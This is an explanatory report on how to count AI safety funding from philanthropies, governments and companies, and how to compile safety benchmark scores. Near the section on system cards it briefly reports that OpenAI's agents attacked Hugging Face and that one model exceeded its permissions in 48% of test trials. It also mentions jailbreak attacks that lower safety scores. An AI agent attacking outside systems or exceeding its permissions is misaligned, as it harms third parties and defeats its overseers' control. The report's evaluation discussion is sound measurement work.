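BlueDot is harder to count because it spends money on courses and staff as well as grants. It received its $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025 and gave out about $9.1 million in the first ten months of 2026. Adding both to a two-year total would count up to $9.1 million twice. But BlueDot has raised $71 million altogether. If that includes Coefficient's grant and the regrants draw on all of BlueDot's funding in proportion, only about 36% of the regrants, or $3.3 million, would be counted twice.

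How to remove duplicates depends on what the total is meant to measure. To measure what funders gave to the field, a compiler should count Coefficient's grant to BlueDot and leave out BlueDot's regrants. To measure what reached individual projects, the compiler should count the regrants and treat the rest of the grant as BlueDot's own spending. The choice also affects which year the money is counted in, since the first method puts all of it in 2025.

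Removing every grant with a shared donor would take too much money out of the total. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (Jacco, 2025) compared lists of grants from several funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Where Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, and the charity evaluator GiveWell listed the same grant, Jacco removed Open Philanthropy's copy. An earlier compiler had removed any GiveWell grant that had Open Philanthropy as a donor. If Open Philanthropy supplied $2 million of a $10 million grant, for example, removing the whole grant would also discard $8 million from other donors.

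Some double-counted grant money can't be traced. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names CSET among FAR.AI's principal supporters in 2025, and Coefficient has funded CSET, but neither it nor Coefficient gives the amount of CSET's support for FAR.AI that came from Coefficient. AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences both back a pooled fund of over £27 million run by the UK AI Security Institute, which doesn't publish each backer's share.

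A transfer can also make the same money count towards two causes. Coefficient invests in some companies that work on AI safety and by default donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the companies. The investment could count as AI funding and the donated shares as a gift to global health. Both labels are reasonable, but a total for all causes should include the money only once.

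### Late and unpublished grants

Manifund found that three large grants were missing from Coefficient's database: $160 million for Resolution (a new alignment research organisation), more than $70 million for Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute to encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. Together they total at least $240 million, about as much as everything the database listed for the AI fund in 2026.

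Grants that are not yet in the database need a separate line with the source of each amount, so that a later editor can delete them once the database includes them. Recipients' announcements are a good source for these grants, especially very large ones. They are less useful for correcting earlier years, because a recipient's total may cover several funders and several years.

Some compilers deal with delays by scaling up a partial year. Jacco judged that GiveWell's 2025 list was complete through June and doubled the amount. Readers pointed out that GiveWell expected to give about $350 million that year, $155 million more than this method implied. One reader also suggested that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of the organization's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Jacco added figures that allowed for Open Philanthropy's unpublished grants and withdrew the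 earlier conclusion that total funding was falling.

Scaling is even less reliable for AI safety, where a few large grants dominate. Multiplying Coefficient's August 2026 commitments by 12 would give $4.2 billion for the year, about four times what it expected to commit.

### How much each choice changes the total

The table shows how each choice, made alone, would change the $566 million for 2025.

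| Choice | Change |
|---|---|
| Leave out Coefficient's GCR Opportunities Fund | −$85m |
| Divide the three multi-year grants among calendar years | −$42m |
| Use Coefficient's reported $351m in place of its AI fund's $324.3m | +$27m |
| Use the GCR Opportunities total from mid-September 2026 | +$12m |
| Add the Future of Life Institute | +$7m |
| Count only SFF's grants for AI | −$5m |
| Remove AISTOF's grants through Manifund | −$2m |

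All the reductions together would lower the total to between $430 million and $450 million, depending on which of Coefficient's funds paid for BlueDot's grant. All the additions together would instead raise it to about $610 million. Traceable regranting, which people often worry about most, matters least here. Manifund also thinks duplicates don't substantially change the overall picture. The scope of Coefficient's funds deserves much more attention.

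Coefficient revised its 2025 total for the GCR Opportunities Fund from $97.0 million in mid-September 2026 to $85.0 million on 1 October, apparently because it changed the dates or categories of some grants. The total was still changing nine months after the year ended, so anyone quoting it should give the date they copied the data.

### Reconciling two figures from Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving reports committing $351 million in 2025 "across our technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding work". The database shows $324.3 million for its whole AI fund, which is $26.7 million less. Manifund treats this as a sign that the database understates Coefficient's AI giving, which may be true, but the two figures cover different things.

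The AI fund includes policy work, which the description of the $351 million doesn't mention. If that figure excludes policy, the comparable part of the AI fund is smaller than $324.3 million. Removing just the $11.5 million for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy leaves $312.8 million and widens the gap to $38.2 million.

The $351 million does include fieldbuilding, some of which Coefficient files outside the AI fund, as it did with the engineers' training programme. If 45% of the $85.0 million in the GCR Opportunities Fund went to AI fieldbuilding, that would add $38.2 million and close the gap completely:

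$324.3m − $11.5m + $38.2m = $351.0m

The 45% is an assumption chosen to make the figures match, and there may be more policy grants to remove. But it shows that Coefficient could have published every AI grant from 2025 and still reported both figures.

The gap could also come from grants missing from Coefficient's databases. These would need to make up 7.6% of the $351 million, which is consistent with Coefficient's statement that the databases contain the "vast majority" of its grants. Delay alone is less likely to explain the gap, since most entries appear within a few months and the comparison was made the following autumn. Grants that Coefficient deliberately withholds could explain it.

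Timing could also explain the difference, since Coefficient might count a commitment in December 2025 that its database dates to January 2026. One grant the size of FAR.AI's would be more than enough. The $351 million may also include contracts or investments that the database omits.

Differences in scope probably explain much of the gap, because fieldbuilding clearly falls under more than one heading. Only a breakdown by programme from Coefficient could show whether they do. Until Coefficient provides one, the $26.7 million shouldn't be treated as an estimate of secret grants, and adding it to the $409.3 million could count fieldbuilding twice.

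### Comparing published totals

Coefficient's published figures for 2025 differ by more than a factor of six:

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $157m | Technical AI safety |
| $324.3m | Published grants from the AI fund, including policy |
| $351m | Commitments for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| $409.3m | Published grants from the AI fund and the GCR Opportunities Fund |
| Over $1bn | All causes, including over $200m from donors other than Good Ventures, its main funding partner |

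The growth rate also depends on what the total includes. Funding for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, a factor of 3.4. The broader total, which includes security and fieldbuilding, rose from $168 million to $351 million, a factor of 2.1. Comparing the $46 million for 2024 with the $351 million for 2025 would suggest nearly eightfold growth, but most of that increase would come from the change in scope.

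Manifund's expected figures for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, 3.3 times the total for 2025, but they are much less reliable. They include a $200 million target that Longview has since removed from its website, and up to $100 million from Macroscopic, which also funds animal welfare and work on democracy. Another $250 million is Manifund's estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, whose "AI resilience" programme covers biological threats and the effects of AI on young people.

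Some of the growth from 2025 to 2026 also comes from missing data for 2025. Manifund expects Astralis, a pooled fund, to give about $100 million in 2026 but has no figure for 2025. Astralis reports deploying more than $30 million in its first 18 months, so its giving in 2025 may well have been substantial.

Funders' plans can change quickly in either direction, so forecasts belong in a separate column from completed grants. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but by September it expected to commit nearly three times as much as in 2025.

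Trace's totals are cumulative, so subtracting one from another doesn't give a year's funding. *Announcing Trace* put the total at $2.8 billion in August 2026, and Manifund put it at $3.5 billion on 1 November. The additional $700 million could include old grants from new sources as well as recent ones. Even figures from the same organisation can differ. For AISTOF in 2026, Trace lists $25 million and the bulletin lists $40 million, perhaps because only the bulletin includes projected giving through the end of the year.

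### The comparison with climate philanthropy

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that AI safety receives too little money compared with other large risks. It estimates that philanthropic funding to reduce climate change was about $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times the philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies roughly $450–750 million for AI safety and security.

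This is much more than the main funders' published figures. For 2024, Coefficient reports $168 million and SFF $41 million. Longview gave less than half of its 2025 total, so probably about $30 million at most, and the LTFF gave $5–6 million a year. These four come to about $245 million. Other donors also gave, and Coefficient may have counted policy grants that its $168 million excludes, but these would have to add about $205 million for the total to reach even $450 million.

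The climate figure also covers more kinds of donor. ClimateWorks' *New report highlights five years of climate philanthropy trends* (2024) puts giving by individuals and foundations at $9.3–15.8 billion. The AI figures come almost entirely from foundations and organised funds, so foundations' climate giving is a fairer comparison. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2024* (2024) gives a figure of $4.8 billion for 2023, also about 20 times $245 million.

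Coefficient's ratio is therefore about right when the donors are similar, though this may be a coincidence, since Coefficient doesn't show its calculation. If other funders gave another $100 million to AI safety in 2024, the ratio would fall to 14. The climate total also covers a broader cause, including efforts to reduce emissions in many parts of the economy, while the AI total leaves out most funding for fairness, privacy and other work that a broad definition of safety would include.

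The ratio has since fallen. The same four funders gave about $447 million in 2025. ClimateWorks says all climate philanthropy grew by 20% in 2023. Even if foundations' climate giving had grown at that rate every year since, it would have been about 15 times what the four funders gave in 2025.

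## Estimating what governments and companies spend

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) received $55 million for all its AI work. An April 2026 letter from members of Congress, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), puts the share for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models for the American government, at $10 million. Cummings (2026) wrote in *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* the same month that CAISI had just received the whole $55 million.

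Governments publish enough about their spending for a reader to catch a mistake like this one. Companies publish far less about what they spend on safety work, so most figures for it are estimates.

### The American budget

American funding goes through several stages, and each produces its own figure. The president requests an amount, Congress appropriates one, and the agency then obligates the money by signing contracts and making other commitments to pay. Congress may also pass a separate law authorising a programme, which allows Congress to fund it but doesn't provide any money. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill to authorise funding for CAISI, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

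NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives CAISI's existing budget as $11 million, slightly more than the letter does, and requests another $16 million, for a total of $27 million. *NIST Budget Update*, a set of slides by Gates and Szakal (2026), gives the requested total as $28 million. The totals probably differ because the two documents measure the increase from different starting points. NIST's whole AI budget would rise by $17.0 million from the amount enacted for 2026, but by $16.1 million from a base that already includes $0.9 million for inflation.

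Neither total belongs in a table of spending. The fiscal year began on 1 October 2026, but on 12 November the Senate Appropriations Committee's version, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was still a draft for the committee and its staff. The bills mostly set amounts for whole accounts, so for a programme as small as CAISI it's better to check the statement that accompanies the bill, such as the committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

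Appropriations and obligations can also give very different trends. These are NIST's figures for all its AI work:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriated | $51.0m | $56.0m | $73.0m (requested) |
| Obligated | $38.2m | $70.0m (planned) | $73.0m (planned) |

From 2025 to 2026, appropriations grew by 10% and obligations by 83%. NIST left $12.8 million of its 2025 appropriation unobligated. It planned to obligate more in 2026 than Congress had appropriated, probably by using money carried over from earlier years. Appropriations better measure what Congress wanted to fund, while obligations are closer to how much work NIST could pay for.

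Not all of CAISI's work is clearly safety research either. About $11 million of the requested increase is for rapid testing of models' capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security, which fits the narrow definition of frontier safety fairly well. The other $5 million is for research and published evaluations, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". Some of that may be safety research, but NIST's description doesn't include a breakdown.

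### The British budget

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own line in the plans of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. The four later years add up to £240 million, a total that is often reported without the number of years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, for example, reports that "£240m will go to the AI Security Institute". Reading this as a yearly budget would overstate it fourfold and make a planned 9% cut look like rapid growth.

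The AI Security Institute gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, which matches the plan only for 2025/26. It also mentions priority access to over £1.5 billion of computing power. The £1.5 billion is the value of national facilities that other researchers also use, so it should not be added to the institute's budget.

Actual spending is harder to find. The spending overview in DSIT's annual report (2026) divides £15.5 billion among public bodies and broad budget areas, with no separate line for AISI. DSIT warned that its plans were a guide and would not necessarily match actual spending. The National Audit Office (2025) found that the department spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024-25, about 11 times AISI's yearly budget. This is a good reason to label the £66 million as planned, though it doesn't show that AISI underspent.

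In October 2026, the government announced more money for AISI as part of a package on AI and security. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* gives these amounts:

| Item | Public money |
|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120m |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m |
| Centre for finding cyber vulnerabilities | £70m |
| Biological surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65m |
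| National Cyber Shield | £60m |
| Total | £415m |

Only 29% of this goes to AISI. Most of the rest would fund the use of AI to defend against diseases and hackers, which is different from making AI systems safe. OpenAI and Anthropic also promised up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Those credits are not government spending, and providing them may cost the companies much less than their face value.

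An AFP report in The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, describes the £120 million as an additional investment, again without giving the period it covers. If it covers the three years from 2027/28, AISI's budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. If AISI had to spend it all in one year, that year's budget would be £180 million. HM Treasury's announcement, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), came out four days before the budget, so the budget documents are the place to look for the period.

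Future figures will also come from a different department. The new government decided in 2026 to disband DSIT, and Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that AISI will move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Someone still following DSIT's budget lines could mistake the move for the end of AISI's funding.

### Research councils, science foundations and international funds

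Specialist institutes are easy to find because they can be searched for by name. But most public research money goes through general funders, which seldom budget for AI safety separately. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the parent body of the UK's research councils, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, but that covers uses of AI in science and industry as well as any safety research. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) lists AI and "Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace" among its agency-wide investments in its 2027 budget request. Counting either as AI safety would include much unrelated work, but ignoring both would miss real safety projects.

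The only reliable method is to work from individual grants. UKRI, NSF and the European Union have public databases of the projects they fund, with descriptions that a person or classifier can label in the same way as abstracts. As with multi-year philanthropic grants, the listed amount normally covers the whole project. Some safety programmes are not listed separately in budgets. For example, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has run a Safeguarded AI programme, but DSIT's plans show only the £220 million for the whole agency in 2026/27.

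EU funding is easy to count twice. DSIT planned to contribute £2.1 billion to EU programmes in 2026/27, mainly for research. If an EU programme pays a British university for a safety project, a total that includes both the grant and a share of Britain's contribution counts some of the same money twice. It is simpler to count only the grant.

Canada's figure needs the same care as Britain's £240 million. In its 2024 budget, the Canadian government promised C$50 million over five years for a national AI safety institute, or C$10 million a year on average. It also promised far more for computing power and for businesses that adopt AI, but that money should be counted as spending on AI policy, not safety.

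### What companies disclose

Government budgets list the institutes they fund, but company accounts group costs by type or line of business, so they don't separate safety researchers' salaries from other research and development costs. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta have long published audited totals for research and development, but these cover everything from phones to advertising software.

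Meta's figures for "safety" mostly cover work on harmful content and abuse on Facebook and Instagram, rather than AI safety research. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 40,000 people at the company worked on safety and security, and that it had invested over $20 billion in this work since 2016. Counting that as AI safety research would make Meta look many times larger than the rest of the field combined.

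OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish research papers and reports on how they tested new models. These describe the companies' safety work but rarely give its cost or the number of people who did it. The best-known exception, a promise OpenAI made about computing power in 2023, was hard to check.

### Safety work that also improves the product

Even a company with perfect accounts would have trouble isolating its safety spending. Companies train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers, which makes the chatbots better at following instructions and less likely to help with harmful requests. Customers want chatbots that follow instructions and would accept some refusals of harmful requests, so a company would pay for much of this training even if it had no interest in safety.

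Delaney, Guest and Williams's count of company safety papers would fall by 39% if the papers on improving human feedback were not classified as safety research.

There are three ways to count spending on shared work. Suppose a company spends $10 million on this kind of training, including $1 million for extra data on dangerous requests that it would not otherwise have bought. Counting the whole activity gives $10 million, counting only work with no commercial purpose might give nothing, and counting the additional cost gives $1 million. The additional cost comes closest to what most people mean by a company's effort on safety, but it depends on what the company would have done otherwise, which outsiders can't observe and managers may not know.

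A much broader definition of safety spending would include the cost of building advanced AI. Semafor describes the view that researchers have to build advanced AI to learn how to protect against it. This is partly true, since nobody can study the failures of a model that doesn't exist. But under this definition, nearly all of a leading company's research budget would count as safety spending, and the figure would no longer show how the company divides its resources.

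### Headcounts and promises of computing power

Without accounts, people usually estimate spending from substitutes. The most natural is the number of safety staff, because a company has to take researchers' time away from other work. But outsiders have to rely on job titles, author lists or what employees tell them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people at most tasks) and that only about 16 remained. This was one person's estimate, and its narrow definition probably excluded many of the people who worked on preventing misuse of OpenAI's existing products. It is also too old to use as a current figure.

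Estimates based on author lists miss staff who test models but don't publish, and they include people who helped with one safety paper and then went back to other work. A company can change its apparent safety headcount by moving safety researchers into product teams. Critics may see that as a cut while the company may call it integration, and headcount alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

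Promises of computing power help estimate a large cost that headcounts leave out. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to give 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Because the promise covered only computing power already secured, the promised amount would be just 2% of the company's total if that total later grew tenfold. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for this research in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share. Analysts should therefore record such commitments as promises rather than spending until someone reports how much computing power the researchers used.

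### Counting laboratory publications

Publications are the only substitute for spending data that outsiders can count without the company's help. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counted 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023.

The author used a language model, Gemini Flash 3, to estimate from each title the probabilities that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to estimate how its safety share had changed. Anthropic's share fell considerably, OpenAI's rose, and Google DeepMind's seemed to rise slightly. The author concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its output around 2023.

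There are too few data to draw a conclusion about effort. OpenAI's posts average about six a year, so reclassifying a single post would change a typical year's share by about 17 percentage points. The posts are also a small part of OpenAI's research. The conference tracker lists 74 safety papers with at least one OpenAI author, while this count includes only 59 OpenAI posts on all subjects.

Titles alone are a weak basis for labels. Anthropic's "Toy Models of Superposition" is a paper on interpretability, but its title doesn't mention safety or even AI. A language model may label a famous paper like this one correctly and still mislabel an obscure one. Rounding each probability to a yes or no adds another error. If ten posts each had a 40% chance of being about safety, we would expect four safety posts, but the method would count none.

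The companies' lists also contain different kinds of items. A blog post may announce a product or summarise months of research, while an index of papers includes minor technical work. The author considers treating every item as equal the biggest fault of the analysis. The author suggests that Anthropic's safety research may have kept its share of the company's work while its product teams began to publish more. For example, if a company went from 10 safety posts out of 12 to 15 out of 30, the safety share of its posts would fall from 83% to 50% even though it published more safety research.

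The count is evidence of what these companies chose to put on their websites, but not of how much money, staff time or computing power any of them spent on safety. Comparing levels between Google DeepMind and the other two is particularly unreliable.

### An estimate with a range

Multiplying the number of safety staff by the cost of each gives a rough figure for company spending:

yearly spending = number of safety staff × yearly cost per person

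NIST's budget request puts the cost of adding 34 posts at $16.05 million, or about $472,000 per post. The average salary is only about $146,000, and the rest pays for benefits, research contracts, equipment and other services. An estimate based on salaries alone would therefore be less than a third of the full cost. As a check, dividing AISI's £66 million by its 100 or more technical staff gives at most £660,000 each, including the cost of policy staff and grants to outside researchers.

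Leading AI companies presumably pay more than a government agency and run larger experiments, so NIST's figure is a reasonable low value. The high value of $2 million is an assumption, as are both staff numbers. The low staff number is 100 people across OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. That averages 25 per company, which is close to Kokotajlo's figures for OpenAI. The high staff number allows for a broader definition that includes people who test models and prevent misuse.

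| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff at the four companies | 100 (assumed) | 1,000 (assumed) |
| Yearly cost per person | $0.47m (NIST) | $2m (assumed) |
| Yearly spending | $47m | $2,000m |

The high result is 42 times the low one, and the number of staff contributes more to this gap than the cost per person. At $1 million per person, changing the number of staff moves the total from $100 million to $1 billion, a factor of ten. With 300 staff, changing the cost per person moves it from $142 million to $600 million, a factor of about four. A reliable headcount would therefore improve the estimate more than reliable data on pay would. Most of the uncertainty about headcount comes from who counts as safety staff.

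The range is too wide to show whether these companies spend more on safety than philanthropists, whose grants came to about $566 million in 2025. The true figure may even fall outside it, because both values for cost per person assume that computing costs grow with the number of staff. A few researchers running experiments on the largest models could easily spend more on computing than on salaries.

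### Whether few publications mean little safety work

Critics often take a short publication record as a sign that a company neglects safety. Semafor noted in 2024 that OpenAI did not appear as a major contributor in ETO's study of safety papers, while Google and Microsoft were among the biggest. Other researchers can check and use published work but not internal work, so when a company publishes very little, people have to trust its claim that it takes safety seriously.

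Companies say that much of their safety work is internal or built into their products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that safety would at some point be "mostly what we think about". This was a prediction rather than a disclosure, but the companies' general point is sound. Testing a model before release and fixing the problems found may reduce risk more than a paper would, and publishing some results, such as details of how a model could help with an attack, could do harm.

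A change in how much companies disclose can also look like a change in how much safety research they do. Semafor reported that large technology companies had been publishing fewer papers since ChatGPT made AI research more commercially valuable. According to the source of the laboratory publication count, safety researchers at Google DeepMind had found it harder to get resources or permission to publish. A low count reflects less safety work if researchers lack resources, but it misses work they have done if they lack permission to publish it.

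Companies correctly point out that a count of papers misses unpublished safety work, though critics are right that such work earns no credit without evidence. The evidence needed is not especially sensitive. A company could report how many full-time staff work on safety under a written definition, how much computing power those staff used in the year, and how much of their work also served a product. An outside auditor could check all three figures without publishing any of the research.

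## Collecting safety benchmark results

AI companies publish test scores much more readily than spending figures, but few of the scores are about safety. Stanford HAI looked at which results the developers of seven leading models had reported. The developers had reported 36 of 63 possible results on nine capability benchmarks, but only five on nine benchmarks for responsible AI, a category that includes safety, fairness and factual accuracy.

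Organisations besides the developers also test models, so there are more safety scores than developers publish. Putting them all in one table is risky because a model's score can depend heavily on who ran the test and how.

### How a model gets a score

A safety benchmark measures how often a model behaves harmfully, or how much it could help someone do harm. HarmBench measures whether models refuse harmful requests. It is one of five benchmarks in HELM Safety, a collection that Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) runs on models from many developers. A HarmBench score in HELM Safety comes from five steps:

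1. The benchmark supplies 400 prompts asking for help with cybercrime, misinformation, chemical or biological harm, and so on.
2. The tester chooses the model's version and settings, such as how long it may reason and whether it gets a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request).
3. A harness, the software that runs the model on the test, sends the prompts and saves the replies.
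4. A judge labels each reply as safe or unsafe. Some benchmarks use people for this, but HELM uses a model.
5. A scoring rule turns the labels into a number. A score of 0.65 corresponds to about 260 safe replies out of 400.

Stanford AIMS Lab notes in its pages on *HarmBench*, *XSTest*, *SimpleSafetyTests* and *Anthropic Red Team* that HELM's versions of these benchmarks differ from the originals.

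| Benchmark | Prompts | Original test | HELM's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 | Wraps requests in 16 kinds of attack | Makes each request directly |
| XSTest (refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous) | 450 | Two people and GPT-4 label replies on a four-level scale | Uses no system prompt |
| SimpleSafetyTests (blunt requests about severe harms) | 100 | Uses two system prompts | Uses no system prompt |
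| Anthropic Red Team | 995 | Records people's attacks on Anthropic's models | Reuses the old transcripts on new models |

A model that refuses a direct request may still comply when the request is part of an attack. HarmBench scores from HELM and from the original test therefore belong in separate columns.

The fifth benchmark, BBQ, measures social bias. HELM averages the scores from all five, which can hide large differences. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) copied these scores from HELM in November 2025, except for the middle column, which is calculated from them.

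| Model | HarmBench | Average of the other four | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

HarmBench accounts for about 80% of the gap between GPT-5's and Grok-4's average scores. Without it, the six models would be almost tied. The averages show that Grok-4 is somewhat less safe than GPT-5, but not that Grok-4 gave unsafe replies to more than half of HarmBench's requests.

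Small differences between scores may be due to chance. With 400 prompts, a score of 0.65 has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so Llama's one-point lead over Gemini on HarmBench does not show a real difference. The average gives each benchmark equal weight, so one prompt in SimpleSafetyTests counts about ten times as much as one in Anthropic Red Team.

Judges make mistakes. If a judge marks 5% of safe replies as unsafe and 20% of unsafe replies as safe, a model with 98% safe replies would score 93.5%, and one with 90% would score 87.5%. Both would look less safe than they are, and the gap between them would shrink from eight points to six. According to Stanford HAI, most models released in 2024 and 2025 have HELM Safety averages between 0.90 and 0.98, so an error rate like this would be as large as many of the differences between models.

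### Grades instead of percentages

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives each system a grade: Poor, Fair, Good, Very Good or Excellent. The paper that introduced it, *AILuminate*, lists 12 categories of hazard:

- violent crimes, nonviolent crimes and sex-related crimes
- child sexual exploitation
- indiscriminate weapons
- suicide and self-harm
- intellectual property, privacy and defamation
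- hate and sexual content
- specialised advice, for example on health or law

According to MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*, the first full version of its safety benchmark had 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test. Keeping the second set private stops developers from training models on it. The combined output of several evaluator models determines which replies break the rules.

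The grades compare each system with reference models. If MLCommons replaced the reference models with safer ones, a system could drop from Good to Fair without any change in its behaviour. A buyer can use the grades to rule out bad products, but they are too coarse to rank the better ones. In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the much smaller Gemma 2 9B both get Very Good, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B get Good.

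MLCommons limited the first version of the benchmark to a single prompt and reply, and left out hazards that need a longer conversation. It also warns of "considerable variance" between test results and actual behaviour, partly because the prompts are a small sample of endless possible ones and partly because automatic judges are unreliable on subjective questions. The benchmark has since grown into a family that includes tests in French, in Chinese and with images. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports a total of 59,624 prompts and 109 models.

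One of the newer tests, from MLCommons, compares each model's safety score in normal use with its score under jailbreak attempts. Stanford HAI reports that nearly every system scored lower under attack, some by a full grade or more. MLCommons identified the models only by number because the test was a trial version, so these results can show a general weakness but can't go in a table of named models.

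### Where to find scores

The first place to look is the system card, a report that a developer publishes with a new model. Its scores are self-reported, meaning the developer ran the test and chose what to publish. Developers can test a model before anyone else has access to it, and they can build tests for problems they have just discovered. For example, OpenAI built one after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its permissions. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%.

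That is a striking improvement, but its significance depends on the number of trials and whether Astra was tested with safeguards. If OpenAI ran 20 trials with Astra, a result of 0% would be consistent with a true rate as high as 14%. With 1,000 trials, the limit would be 0.3%. The 48% is for Sol without the public version's safeguards, so a fair comparison requires testing Astra without them too.

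Independent leaderboards such as HELM Safety test every model the same way, which makes them the best source for comparing developers. HELM Safety version 1.17.0 covers 81 models. But leaderboards have gaps too. When the Future of Life Institute copied HELM's scores, it found none for Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

Government institutes test models too. Stanford HAI lists operational institutes in the UK, the US, Japan, Singapore and Israel. Their main job is to inform governments, so they may not publish everything they find. Private evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, may also get access to models before release. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) pointed out that outsiders could not corroborate the results of such tests.

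Even an external evaluation may not be fully independent. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post on the results. METR understood the review as a check for confidential information and says it did not change any conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR advises against treating the evaluation as formal oversight. The published numbers are still better evidence than self-reported ones because METR collected the data, but the approval process is a greater concern for results that are never published.

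Compilations save time but may combine scores with opinions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* explains that seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators, including benchmark results, policies and the companies' survey answers. These grades are judgements about companies, so they don't belong in a table of model scores. Compilations are most useful for finding the original sources, and the scores should be copied from those.

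### What the AI Index found

These are the numbers of benchmarks with a reported result in Stanford HAI's tables:

| Model | Capability (out of 9) | Responsible AI (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (out of 63) | 36 (57%) | 5 (8%) |

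These counts support Stanford HAI's view that developers seldom report safety results, but its claim that almost all of them report capability results is slightly overstated. Grok 4.1 has no capability results, and two other models have only three each.

The five responsible AI results allow at most one comparison between two models on one benchmark. Only GPT-5.2 has a result on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks, and it has no other responsible AI results. The other four results belong to Claude and Mistral, so no benchmark can have results from more than two of the seven models.

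The count also depends on Stanford HAI's choice of nine benchmarks: BBQ, HarmBench, Cybench, SimpleQA, Toxic WildChat, StrongREJECT, WMDP, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay. A developer that published dozens of safety results, but only on its own tests, would still get zero. The nine also measure different things. SimpleQA tests factual accuracy, while Cybench tests hacking skill, where a higher score may mean more danger.

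It is also unclear how Stanford HAI collected the results. The appendix says that capability scores elsewhere in the AI Index come from leaderboards, company papers, blog posts and product releases, and that Stanford HAI assumes companies' scores are accurate. For the responsible AI chapter, the appendix describes only how Stanford HAI counted conference papers. It doesn't list the documents Stanford HAI searched for the table or say whether a modified version of a benchmark counted. Because there are only seven models, anyone who wants to rely on the figure of five could search the system cards themselves.

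A model with an empty cell in the table may still have a score elsewhere. Llama 4 Maverick has no responsible AI results in the table, but HELM Safety has scores for it on all five of its benchmarks, including BBQ and HarmBench. Stanford HAI suggests that the gap exists partly because fairness depends on context, so a measure that works for a hiring tool may not work in a clinic. That justifies caution with BBQ, but it doesn't justify leaving out HarmBench, which HELM runs in the same way on dozens of models.

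### When the weakest models don't report

Developers have a reason to publish good results and leave out bad ones. For example, if five models take the same safety test, the developers of the two with the lowest scores might not publish them.

| Model | True score | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 95 |
| B | 90 | 90 |
| C | 85 | 85 |
| D | 60 | – |
| E | 50 | – |
| Average | 76 | 90 |

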